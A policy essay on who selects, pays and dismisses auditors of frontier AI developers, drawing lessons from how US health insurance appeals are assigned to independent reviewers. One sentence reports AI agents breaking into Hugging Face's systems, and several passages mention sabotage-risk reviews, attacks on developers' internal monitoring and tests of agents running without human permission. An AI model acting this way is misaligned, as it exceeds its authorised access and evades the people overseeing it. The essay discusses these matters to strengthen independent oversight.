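# Assigning Auditors to Frontier AI Developers: What the Rules for US Health Insurance Appeals Can and Cannot Offer

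## The problem: AI developers choose and pay the auditors who judge them

In a frontier AI audit, an outside auditor examines a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are familiar examples, though each law sets its own threshold for which companies qualify. The auditor studies a developer's models, safeguards and practices, using information the public cannot see, and then reports a judgement.

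In the United States, outside scrutiny of these companies has so far depended mostly on their consent. In December 2026, six of them (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and each company hires its own auditor. The Illinois law of 2026 makes audits a legal duty for the largest developers, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would, but both let the developer pick its auditor, and the auditor's customer is still the company it audits, as it is under the pledge.

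### What an audit examines, and why outsiders have to trust it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what these audits should look like. (Many of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the field growing.) It defines auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor assesses the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. This involves examining the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and governance, meaning who approves a release, who is accountable for an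 incident, and whether staff cut corners.

A test of a single model covers much less. The tester gives the model tasks and measures, say, how well it can carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) deals with tests of this kind. Their results can be correct and still mislead readers about the company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once, so a tester can examine the well-behaved flagship and never see an internal model with wider permissions. The same model can become more dangerous when an engineer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A tester also learns little from the public product's defences about whether a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the company's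 servers and run them without safeguards.

This is why an audit covers the whole company, though it can include narrower reviews. For instance, *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own published safety rules.

Much of the evidence has to stay confidential. Details of a safeguard can help people break it, and a developer may run its most dangerous systems only inside the company. Outsiders then have nearly nothing but the published report. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, has done several reviews using confidential material. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR described the redactions publicly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)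 drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. To protect such material, METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with.

Readers of the finished review cannot redo the work, so they can only ask whether the reviewer was competent and free to report what it found. Knowing how the reviewer got the job helps answer that question.

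### Current practice: private contracts

So far, developers have usually hired their reviewers by private agreement. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate one-off, confidential contracts, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms on scope, access and publication. Assessors seldom get more than a few weeks, and sometimes get only days. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes much the same arrangement more approvingly in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Developers bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the developer decides what those times and depths are.

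OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with external assessors, which is more than most developers have done. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors sign non-disclosure agreements that cover the agreement itself, and they must submit research for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says it reviews the research to protect confidentiality and check factual accuracy. Both reasons are legitimate, but a right of approval gives OpenAI more control than either requires. OpenAI also reported in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model.

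This work has grown quickly. For 2026 alone, METR's *Updates* page lists tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and two exercises in which researchers spent three weeks attacking a developer's internal monitoring. But auditors still need the developer's consent to get access, even after something has gone badly wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

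The White House accord does little to change the terms on which developers hire auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

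### How a report can tilt without a bribe

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, and promises that payment never depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues think that rule is necessary but far from enough, because an auditor may still believe that its next contract or round of access depends on a favourable finding.

There are only a few frontier developers, so an auditor that fails to win its next contract with one may lose a large part of its income. Other professions commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that auditors of frontier AI may find it hard to stay under such a limit. They also cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million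 for consulting, so a partner at Andersen would have had a strong reason to protect the relationship.

An evaluator that turns down AI companies' money can still be influenced by its need for access to their models. METR is funded mostly by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to judge whether AI agents inside those companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results. The companies shared their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave silently before approving the release of its non-public information. Companies could also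 redact that information, and METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR openly explained why. Its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller judgement calls. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and the admission does not show that any of them is wrong. But the admission is unusually good evidence that the pressure exists, because METR was describing its own conduct and the companies were not paying it.

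However, both monitoring exercises on METR's list ended with METR announcing new vulnerabilities, one set at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. So a reviewer that needs a company's consent can still publish findings the company would rather not hear. It is much less clear how far this applies to a commercial firm, which would face the same pressure over access and also need the fee.

The remaining source of bias is the developer's choice among auditors, which would matter even if every auditor were incorruptible. Auditors differ in method and temperament, and so in strictness, the chance that an auditor reports a real deficiency. Suppose three honest auditors have strictness of 90, 70 and 40 per cent. If a lottery picks among them, a real deficiency goes unreported one time in three. If the developer knows their records and picks the most lenient, it goes unreported three times in five, although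 no auditor has changed their judgement.

In auditor shopping, a company looks for the auditor likely to be most lenient. A developer may also end up with a lenient auditor without any bad intent, by rehiring whoever was "easy to work with". Brundage and colleagues argue mainly from other industries, where letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems, and they warn of "rubber stamping" like that seen in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A lenient audit may be worse than none because it lends the developer credibility. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, similarly argues in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

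### Four levers

It helps to ask separately who selects the auditor, who pays, who can dismiss the auditor, and who sets the scope of the work, because people who worry about auditor independence often treat choosing and paying as one thing. In METR's pilot, donors covered the evaluator's costs, but the companies still controlled selection and dismissal, since each had chosen to let METR in and could withdraw partway through.

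Payment has had the most attention. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of letting the audited company pay in an appendix, where they note that philanthropy and developers' fees fund most assessment today. The payer could instead be an insurer, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or the whole industry through a levy. They find insurers and regulators especially promising; an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it wants an accurate report. But they consider the evidence on all of these models thin and recommend none of them, asking instead for urgent research and for progress by the end of 2026. A levy could still fund an auditor whom the developer had picked.

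Control over choosing auditors can shift a little even within a company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, may request an external review of the company's risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) reports that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

A developer's power to dismiss its auditor can undo the benefit of having someone else choose the auditor. If the first month is worrying, the developer can end the engagement and get a second auditor, and perhaps a third.

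Developers can also influence an audit by limiting its scope, which may be the easiest method to overlook. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, runs the tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Even a strict auditor, if hired only to examine a chatbot, will not report on how the company stores its model weights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as problems emerge. They also propose standard terms of engagement, partly to make auditor shopping harder. Standard terms would reduce bargaining over scope and access, but the developer would still choose whom to hire.

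### Steering, and a system that took the choice away

Auditor shopping is one form of steering, which means influencing who reviews a case in order to influence the result. If a government agency assigns the auditor, its officials can steer too, by sending a friendly auditor to a favoured company or a hostile one to a company that has annoyed the administration. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones partly because they expect spreading authority to make politically motivated investigations less likely.

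Auditors can also attract work by offering low prices, quick audits or a reputation for not making trouble. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, warns that without rules, firms that do the work properly risk being undercut by those that don't. A reform that addresses only the developer's choice of auditor could leave auditors competing in the same ways for work from whoever assigns it.

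American health insurance faced a related conflict and stopped letting either side pick the reviewer for a particular appeal. When an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, the patient can seek external review, in which an accredited independent review organisation decides the case through its own clinicians. A state official assigns the organisation, or an employer's plan must rotate its cases among several. Like AI auditors, these reviewers judge a company that would often prefer a particular answer. But they settle disputes about one patient's treatment, while an AI auditor may spend months inside one of a handful of companies, looking for problems nobody has yet identified. Would the rules that assign health insurance appeals also stop AI developers from steering their audits?

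## How health insurance appeals are assigned to outside reviewers

External review mostly covers refusals that turn on medical judgement: the insurer thinks the treatment is unnecessary, say, or experimental, or that a cheaper setting would do. If the insurer refused because the patient was never enrolled, external review can't help. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 made most private health plans offer it. (The main exception is for "grandfathered" plans, which already existed when the Act passed and have kept their terms largely unchanged.)

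Two federal departments have issued near-identical regulations on external review. The Department of Health and Human Services' version is *Internal claims and appeals and external review processes* (2020), at section 147.136 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Labor's version is at section 2590.715-2719 of title 29 (2021). Their current form comes from a final rule in the Federal Register (2015), which applied to plan years from January 2017. Both borrow heavily from the *Uniform Health Carrier External Review Model Act* (2010), a template for state laws from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the officials who regulate insurers in each state.

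### One refused claim, from internal appeal to binding decision

Suppose that Dana, an invented patient, needs spinal surgery, and her insurer refuses to approve it as medically unnecessary. Her employer bought the policy from an insurance company, and her state has adopted the Model Act as written. (Real states adjust the details.)

Dana first has to ask the insurer to reconsider, and the NAIC's model notice gives her 180 days to do it. The people who review her request work with the insurer but had no part in the first refusal. Federal rules forbid the insurer to hire, pay or promote them based on how likely they are to uphold refusals. If Dana has no written answer after 30 days, she can go straight to external review. If she had already had the surgery and wanted her money back, she would have to wait for the internal appeal to finish before seeking external review. If a delay would seriously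 endanger her health, she can file both appeals at once.

Say the insurer refuses again. Dana now has four months to send a request to the state insurance commissioner, and from then on nearly every step has a deadline:

1. Within one business day, the commissioner sends the insurer a copy of the request.
2. Within five business days, the insurer checks that Dana was covered, that the policy covers this kind of surgery when it is necessary, that she has finished the internal appeal, and that her paperwork is complete. It reports back within one more business day.
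3. Within one business day of hearing that the request is eligible, the commissioner assigns an independent review organisation (IRO) and tells the insurer which one.
4. The insurer has five business days to give the IRO the documents behind its refusal. Dana has five business days to add evidence of her own, such as a letter from her surgeon, and the IRO forwards it to the insurer within one business day.
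5. Within 45 days of receiving the request, the IRO sends its written decision and reasons to Dana, the insurer and the commissioner.

So Dana's case can take eight business days to reach a reviewer and another 45 days to be decided. In an urgent case, the IRO has at most 72 hours to decide.

In the second step, the insurer decides whether Dana's request is eligible, but its decision isn't final. If it declares the request ineligible, she can appeal to the commissioner, who can send the case to an IRO anyway. If the insurer fails to hand over its documents on time, the IRO may stop the review and decide in Dana's favour.

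The IRO's clinicians review the case afresh and aren't bound by the insurer's earlier conclusions. They consider Dana's records, her doctor's recommendation, professional guidelines and the insurer's criteria, but they can't award a benefit that the policy excludes. In disputes over experimental treatments, the IRO must follow the majority of its clinical reviewers, and it brings in another reviewer if they split evenly.

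If the IRO sides with Dana, the insurer must approve the surgery immediately. Under the federal standards, the insurer must provide the benefit even if it plans to challenge the decision in court, unless a judge rules otherwise. If the IRO sides with the insurer, Dana can't ask for a second external review of the same refusal, although she may still be able to sue.

The insurer pays the IRO whichever way the decision goes. The federal standards let a state keep a small filing fee for patients if it had already authorised one in November 2015. The fee can't exceed $25 a case or $75 a year, and the patient gets it back if she wins. Iowa charges patients nothing. Under the Iowa Legislature's *External Review* (2011), an insurer that thinks an IRO has overcharged can object, and the commissioner settles the dispute if the two can't agree within 30 days. So the insurer can't easily use the bill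 to pressure the reviewer.

Dana's insurer pays for the review but has no say in who does it, and it can't dismiss an IRO that seems likely to rule against it. It can end the review early only by agreeing to cover the surgery. METR's pilot was nearly the reverse, since the AI companies didn't pay for it but could leave.

### Who gets onto a state's list

The commissioner can assign only IROs from an approved list. The first safeguard is that a state may approve only IROs accredited by a nationally recognised private body. Under the Model Act, approval lasts two years, and the commissioner must remove an IRO from the list if it loses its accreditation or falls below the minimum standards.

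Those standards also cover the individual clinicians who review cases. A reviewer must be an expert in the patient's condition, with recent or current experience treating it. Reviewers need an unrestricted licence and, if they are physicians, certification from the medical board for the relevant specialty. Clinicians are ineligible if their disciplinary record raises serious doubts about their competence or character.

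States add their own requirements. The Indiana Department of Insurance's *Certification of Independent Review Organizations* (2012) requires IROs to reapply each year. An applicant must name its directors, anyone who holds 10% or more of its voting shares, and every hospital and managed care company with which it does health-related business. It must also promise not to raise its fees during the year and to accept every eligible case that the rotation sends it. An IRO that could turn down awkward cases would have some influence over how cases are assigned.

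Oregon gives its officials a much bigger role in choosing the pool. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Director to contract with independent review organizations to provide external review*, the state can contract with no more than five IROs at a time, for two years each. The director of the state's consumer and business services department asks for public comment before signing or renewing a contract, and weighs the bidders' expertise, professionalism, cost and past performance. The director therefore chooses which firms can receive cases, and each case then goes to one of them at random.

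An IRO cannot be on the list if it owns, controls or belongs to an insurer, a health plan, an employer that sponsors a plan, or a trade association of plans, insurers or health care providers. In a particular case, neither the IRO nor the clinician reviewing it may have a material professional, family or financial conflict with the insurer or its managers, the patient, the doctor who recommended the treatment, the hospital that would provide it, or the company that makes the drug or device. A conflict can bias a reviewer toward the patient as well as toward the insurer. A surgeon who consults for the maker of a spinal implant, for example, has a reason to favour Dana.

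Much depends on what counts as "material". In a note to its Model Act, the NAIC gives the examples of a reviewer who also has a contract to treat the insurer's members and one who has admitting rights at the hospital where the disputed treatment would take place. It leaves each state to decide whether either tie disqualifies the reviewer, because a specialist in a small market may have ties to everyone.

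The problem also has a more commercial version, in which an insurer may pay a firm to help with its internal appeals while the state assigns that same firm to review the insurer's refusals externally. NAIRO, the trade association for IROs, says its members are deeply involved in managing both internal and external appeals for most of the American health payment system. The ban on common ownership doesn't cover such a contract, which matters only if someone decides that it amounts to a material financial conflict.

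### How states hand out the cases

The federal standards give states some choice in how to assign IROs. A state or an independent body must assign them at random or by another impartial method, such as rotation, and they are "in no event selected by the issuer [the insurer], plan, or the individual". States have made different choices within these limits.

Illinois assigns cases by rotation, although it calls the method random. Under the Illinois Department of Insurance's *Random Selection of IROs by Director* (2015), a computer works through the approved IROs in turn. In an urgent case, the state may also consider time zones, presumably to avoid sending a case with a 72-hour deadline to an office that has closed for the night.

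Over many cases, rotation and a lottery give each independent review organization (IRO) about the same share of the work, but rotation is easier to predict. For example, the Indiana Department of Insurance's *IRO Rotation Assignment List* (2025) lists 17 IROs in a fixed order, and each insurer must go through all of them before it gets the same one again. An insurer that remembers its last reviewer therefore knows which one comes next. Its ability to exploit this is limited because patients decide when to appeal, but it could still reverse a borderline refusal when the next reviewer is strict and defend a similar one when the next reviewer is lenient.

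South Dakota assigns each case at random, but only among approved IROs qualified to review it, given the kind of treatment involved and any conflicts of interest. The South Dakota Legislature's *Director assignment of independent review organization* (2010) copies this rule almost word for word from the Model Act. Dana's case needs a reviewer who knows spinal surgery, but each filter makes the draw less random. If only two IROs on the list have a suitable spinal surgeon, and one of them has a conflict, the other is certain to get the case.

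In Iowa, by contrast, the commissioner first assigns the next IRO in the rotation, which then has two business days to report that it has a conflict or lacks the expertise. This is simpler to run, since the state doesn't need to know every reviewer's specialties and business ties in advance, but it relies on the IRO to disclose its own problems. Under the Texas Administrative Code (2025), the Texas insurance department screens for conflicts between the IRO and the insurer before randomly assigning the case, and the IRO then screens its own clinicians.

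Iowa's commissioner also sees each decision in draft, before the patient or the insurer does. The commissioner can ask only for changes needed to meet the legal requirements for such decisions, but most people designing a system to resist political pressure would probably still prefer that no official see the result early.

Oregon assigns cases at random among its five or fewer IROs, and the statute allows the insurer "only one opportunity to reject" the IRO assigned to a particular case. The statute doesn't require a reason and gives the patient no matching right. The Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's instructions to insurers, *External review of health care decisions*, instead let either side object within three days if it has evidence of a conflict of interest, and the state then assigns another IRO. If that is the only way to reject an IRO, an insurer would have little room to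 do so merely because it dislikes the IRO's record. Neither text settles whether the division would honour an unexplained rejection.

### Nobody picks from a menu

States keep lists of approved IROs and often publish them, but nobody asks Dana or her insurer for a preference. The commissioner assigns the IRO before either of them hears a name. Even Oregon's veto only lets the insurer reject one IRO, not choose the next.

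Some of the wording in state law gives the mistaken impression that insurers choose their own reviewers. Under the Indiana Code's *Requirements for external grievance procedure; independent review organizations*, the insurer must "select" an independent review organization from the certified list. But the same sentence requires it to use every organization on the list before repeating one. Since 2012, the state's insurance department has said that it makes the assignments itself, citing the federal ban on selection by the insurer.

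The impression also has some basis in history. An older Illinois law, which came before the Supreme Court, had the patient, her primary care doctor and the insurer choose the reviewer jointly. Illinois now assigns reviewers by computer.

Only some plans can still choose their external review procedure. The federal health department runs its own process through a single contractor, Maximus. *Standards for Self-Insured Non-Federal Governmental Health Plans and Health Insurance Issuers* (2017), from the department's Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), explains that a self-insured plan for state or local government workers can use that process or make its own contracts with IROs. An insurer in a state whose own process falls short of the federal standards has the same choice. A plan that chooses the federal process gets Maximus and has no further choice.

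### Why employers' own plans follow a different rule

The process in Dana's case depended on her employer having bought insurance. Many employers instead run self-insured plans, which pay claims from the employer's own money. The state commissioner usually has no power to assign reviewers to these plans because of ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefits.

ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, a very broad category. But its saving clause exempts much of that category by sparing state laws that regulate insurance. U.S. Supreme Court justices have complained that the wording seems "simultaneously to preempt everything and hardly anything". The Court settled whether ERISA overrides state external review laws in *Rush Prudential HMO, Inc. v. Moran* (2002).

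Debra Moran had health coverage through her husband's employer, which had bought it from Rush Prudential, a health maintenance organisation (HMO). An HMO charges a fixed fee per member and arranges the member's care. In 1996 Moran developed pain and numbness in her right shoulder. When physiotherapy and similar treatments failed, her doctor recommended an unconventional operation by a surgeon outside Rush's network. Rush refused and offered standard surgery by one of its own surgeons instead.

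In January 1998 Moran demanded the independent review that Illinois law guaranteed her. Rush didn't provide it, so she sued. While the case went on, she had the surgery at her own expense and sent Rush a bill for $94,841.27. Three doctors Rush consulted said the surgery had been unnecessary. A state court then ordered the independent review, and the reviewer, a reconstructive surgeon at Johns Hopkins, found that the surgery had been necessary. Rush still wouldn't pay, arguing that ERISA overrode the Illinois law.

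The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by five votes to four. The Illinois law clearly related to employee benefit plans, so it survived only if it regulated insurance. Rush argued that an HMO is a health care provider, not an insurer. The majority answered that an HMO is also an insurer, because it collects a fixed fee and bears the loss when a member needs expensive care.

Rush's second argument, probably its better one, was that Congress had meant lawsuits under ERISA to be the only remedy for people in employee plans, and that Illinois had in effect added binding arbitration. The dissenters found this persuasive. The majority replied that Moran could win only the benefit she could already sue for under ERISA. It also thought the review was more like a second opinion than arbitration, because the reviewer was a doctor who used the medical records to decide only whether the treatment was medically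 necessary.

So states can impose external review on insurers, including those that sell to employers. But the argument runs through the saving clause, and the saving clause needs an insurer. A self-insured plan has none, and ERISA forbids states to treat the plan itself as one. As the Department of Labor puts it, ERISA ordinarily keeps state external review from applying to most self-insured plans. (Plans for state and local government workers are an exception.)

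Congress kept this division when it made external review a national requirement in 2010. An insurer follows its state's process if that process meets federal standards. Plans not covered by a state process follow a federal one. A self-insured plan can opt into the state process where the state allows it, as Iowa does. Otherwise, a private employer's self-insured plan must contract with independent review organizations itself. CMS confirms that such a plan can't use the process run by Maximus.

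The legal history explains why state commissioners don't assign these cases, but not why the plan should. The federal government already had a process in which the plan doesn't choose the reviewer, and it made a policy choice to keep private employers' plans out of it. That choice matters to anyone who wants to copy the external review rule, because there are two routes, and they differ in who chooses the reviewer, which is the feature people want to copy.

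### The pool that a plan builds for itself

Most of Dana's case would have been the same on the ERISA route. She would still have had four months to ask for a review. The IRO would still have reviewed the case from the beginning and had 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in an emergency, and its decision would have bound the plan. She would have paid nothing.

But she would have sent her request to the plan instead of to a commissioner. The plan would have checked whether the request was eligible, and no commissioner could have overruled its decision. If it found the request ineligible, it would have had to give her the reasons and the phone number of the Labor Department's benefits agency. The plan would also have assigned the IRO.

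The Code of Federal Regulations limits how a health plan chooses the independent review organisation (IRO) for an appeal. The IRO must be accredited by URAC, a private accrediting body, or by a similar organisation. The plan must contract with at least three IROs and rotate cases among them, or use another independent and unbiased method such as a random draw. No IRO may be eligible for a financial incentive based on how likely it is to support refusals. The plan also has a general duty to ensure that the process is independent and unbiased.

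When the three-IRO rule was still part of a temporary safe harbour, federal officials said in CMS's *Affordable Care Act Implementation FAQs* that a plan with fewer than three IROs hadn't automatically broken the law and could show in other ways that its process was fair. The regulation now requires three.

A self-insured plan often hires an outside company, called a third-party administrator, to process its claims. In the same guidance, CMS accepted that the administrator could hold the contracts with the IROs, as long as the plan still carried out its duty to monitor the companies it hires. So a company that handles the refusals may also assemble the group of reviewers who judge them.

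Once the plan has its three IROs, rotation prevents it from picking a reviewer for a particular patient, so it can't save the IRO most favorable to it for the most expensive claim. But rotation doesn't make the three a fair sample of the IROs the plan could have hired. The plan chooses them, and the regulation doesn't require it to choose blindly, keep an IRO for any minimum time, or explain why it has replaced one. This route also lacks the state route's detailed list of forbidden ties, although the accreditation standards may partly make up for that.

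A plan that deliberately hired IROs for their leniency toward it would arguably breach its general duty to keep the process unbiased. The breach would be hard to prove, because the plan could cite legitimate reasons for its choice, such as cost, speed or good service. A plan could also end up with lenient IROs in good faith, by keeping those whose decisions seemed sensible to it.

The ban on financial incentives stops a plan from paying an independent review organization (IRO) extra for upholding refusals, but the IRO still has a financial reason to keep the plan's business. It is paid for each case, and it gets no more cases from a plan that lets their contract lapse.

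### Five reviewers under four rules

An invented example shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose there are five reviewers, with strictness of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. In an appeal, overturning a wrongful refusal is the equivalent of reporting a real deficiency. Suppose the company under review knows all five numbers and wants the most lenient reviewer it can get.

If the company chooses freely, it hires the first reviewer every time. That reviewer's strictness is 0.20, so four out of five real problems go unreported.

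If a state official draws one of the five at random, the company faces the average:

(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.40

Now give the company one unexplained rejection, which is the most generous reading of Oregon's statute. If it rejects the first reviewer, the official redraws from the other four, and the company has to accept the result. It will reject a reviewer who is stricter than the average of the remaining four:

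| First reviewer drawn | Average of the other four | What the company does | Strictness it can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | accepts | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.425 | accepts | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | makes no difference | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | rejects | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | rejects | 0.35 |

Each row is equally likely, so the company can expect the average of the last column, which is 1.625 ÷ 5 = 0.325.

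In the last case, the company follows the ERISA rule. It contracts with the three most lenient reviewers and rotates its cases among them honestly. Their average is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.30.

Moving from free choice to a random draw doubles strictness, from 0.20 to 0.40. Letting the company veto one name removes a bit over a third of that gain, and letting it build its own pool removes half. I would have guessed that the veto removed more, since it lets the company react to a particular name.

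Requiring a pool of at least three reviewers also becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of reviewers grows. Suppose there were 17 reviewers, as on Indiana's list, instead of five, with strictness spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6. A random draw would still give an average strictness of 0.40, and a draw with one rejection would give about 0.34. But the three most lenient reviewers would be at 0.2, 0.225 and 0.25, so a company that rotated among them would face an average of 0.225, barely stricter than the 0.2 it would face if it could choose freely.

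The company also doesn't need to know how strict each reviewer is at the start. Suppose it unknowingly hires the three of the five reviewers with strictness of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their average is 0.40, the same as a random draw from all five. After a year of decisions, it lets the strictest reviewer's contract lapse and hires the one at 0.3. The average falls to 0.30, even though every case has gone to the next reviewer in line.

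How quickly a real plan could learn this much depends on how many appeals it has. An employer with ten a year would struggle to tell a reviewer at 0.3 from one at 0.5, because chance differences between cases would hide the gap. An administrator that handles appeals for hundreds of employers would find out much sooner. Some of the evidence is also public. Oregon and the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, which assigns its own cases by rotation, both let anyone read past IRO decisions online.

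## How well assignment has kept those reviewers independent

Three state-certified IROs decide New York's external appeals, and the state publishes unusually detailed data on them. In April 2026, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a study by Ayesha Rahim, Joseph Dov Bruch and colleagues of 51,394 New York appeals that closed between May 2019 and December 2025. The reviewers overturned the insurer's refusal in 46.7% of them, according to *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* (2026), a MedPage Today article reprinted by MHANYS, a mental health association.

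Other counts are similar. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* reported that health plans lost 46% of 51,236 cases in California, New York, Washington and Oregon from 2019 to 2023. New York supplied about two-thirds of those cases, so this count shares much of its evidence with the previous one. California Healthline's *Few Patients Use External Review Programs to Resolve Disputes with Health Plans* gives an average of 45% from an older report, written when 41 states had external review programmes.

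So these reviewers don't automatically side with insurers, but it's much harder to say whether they are as independent as they should be.

### What an overturn rate measures

According to press accounts of the New York study, reviewers overturned between 30% and 78% of refusals, depending on the type of care. The highest rate was for home health care, where they overturned 78.4% of 6,469 refusals. Rates also varied by insurer, according to Healthcare Dive. Centers Plan for Healthy Living had the highest, at 85%, and Metroplus Health Plan had one of only about 36%. Both ranges describe the refusals that reached the reviewers, and neither compares one reviewer with another.

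An overturn rate mixes the quality of the refusals with the behaviour of the reviewer:

overturn rate = (share of refusals that were wrong × chance of overturning a wrong one) + (share that were right × chance of overturning a right one)

The published overturn rate alone does not show how well reviewers do their job. Suppose they never overturn a refusal that was right. If half the refusals they see are wrong and they catch 90% of those, they overturn 45% of all cases. If 90% of the refusals are wrong and they catch only half of those, they also overturn 45%, even though they fail half the patients they should help.

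To separate them, someone would have to know which refusals were wrong without relying on the reviewer's answer. Rahim and colleagues assumed that an overturned refusal had been a mistake, which is reasonable for studying insurers but can't help check the reviewers. Rahim told MedPage Today that, without a comparison group, the study couldn't separate the influence of independent clinicians from that of the kinds of case they receive.

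Those cases are a tiny and unusual selection. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims to their insurer. The insurers' data showed at least 5,881 external appeals, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld on internal appeal. The campaign group People's Action (2025) counts more than 59 million denied claims a year in New York, where Rahim and colleagues found 9,805 external appeals for 2025. Most of the 59 million would not have qualified for external appeal, because they were about paperwork or whether the patient was covered. But even if just one in a hundred involved medical judgement, only about one in sixty of those reached a reviewer.

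The selection can raise or lower the rate. Patients with hopeless cases may give up early, which would leave the reviewer with a larger share of wrongful refusals. Insurers can also reverse their worst refusals during the internal appeal, which would leave a smaller share.

The change over time is just as hard to interpret. New York's overturn rate rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025. Reviewers may have become more willing to overrule insurers, insurers may have started refusing more care that they should have covered, or patients and doctors may have got better at writing appeals. The number of appeals also rose, from 4,128 to 9,805, but the 2019 figure covers only seven months because the study's data begin on 31 May of that year.

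### Same state, same treatment, different reviewers

Comparing reviewers who receive similar cases avoids much of this problem. New York law makes that possible by requiring the state to assign appeals at random, as the text on FindLaw shows. If assignment is random, a large and lasting difference between IROs probably comes from the IROs themselves.

Brooks, Sio and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Review Organization and Proton Therapy*, published such figures for one treatment. Proton therapy is a form of radiation treatment that uses protons in place of the usual X-rays, and insurers often refuse to pay for it. The table groups their yearly figures for New York into pairs of years and shows how many refusals each IRO overturned. (The first IRO has also operated as Kepro and Acentra Health.)

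| Years | IMEDECS | IPRO | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 2 of 31 (6%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| 2021–22 | 16 of 64 (25%) | 26 of 32 (81%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| 2023–24 | 19 of 42 (45%) | 18 of 36 (50%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| All six years | 37 of 137 (27%) | 54 of 91 (59%) | 40 of 68 (59%) |

If the three IROs had been equally likely to overturn a refusal, totals this far apart would occur by chance less than one time in a million. The mix of cancers doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Prostate cases rarely succeed, and New York had 31 of them. Even if IMEDECS had received all 31, its overturn rate for the remaining cases would have been 32%, still far below the other two.

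IMEDECS handled 46% of the cases, though an even three-way draw would have given it about a third. Perhaps the other two IROs had more conflicts of interest or fewer suitable specialists. The law also lets the state leave out an IRO that charges too much. Any of these could have given IMEDECS a somewhat different mix of patients, so the comparison is good evidence but not a clean experiment.

A higher overturn rate also doesn't prove that an IRO is more accurate. Several of the paper's authors work at centres that provide proton therapy, and they would naturally want more approvals. Their reading of the decisions does show how honest reviewers could disagree, though. On one panel, a reviewer approved the treatment because a comparison of radiation doses favoured protons, while a colleague refused it on the same data because the doses didn't cross recognised safety thresholds. Some reviewers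 accepted published studies as sufficient, while others wanted randomised trials.

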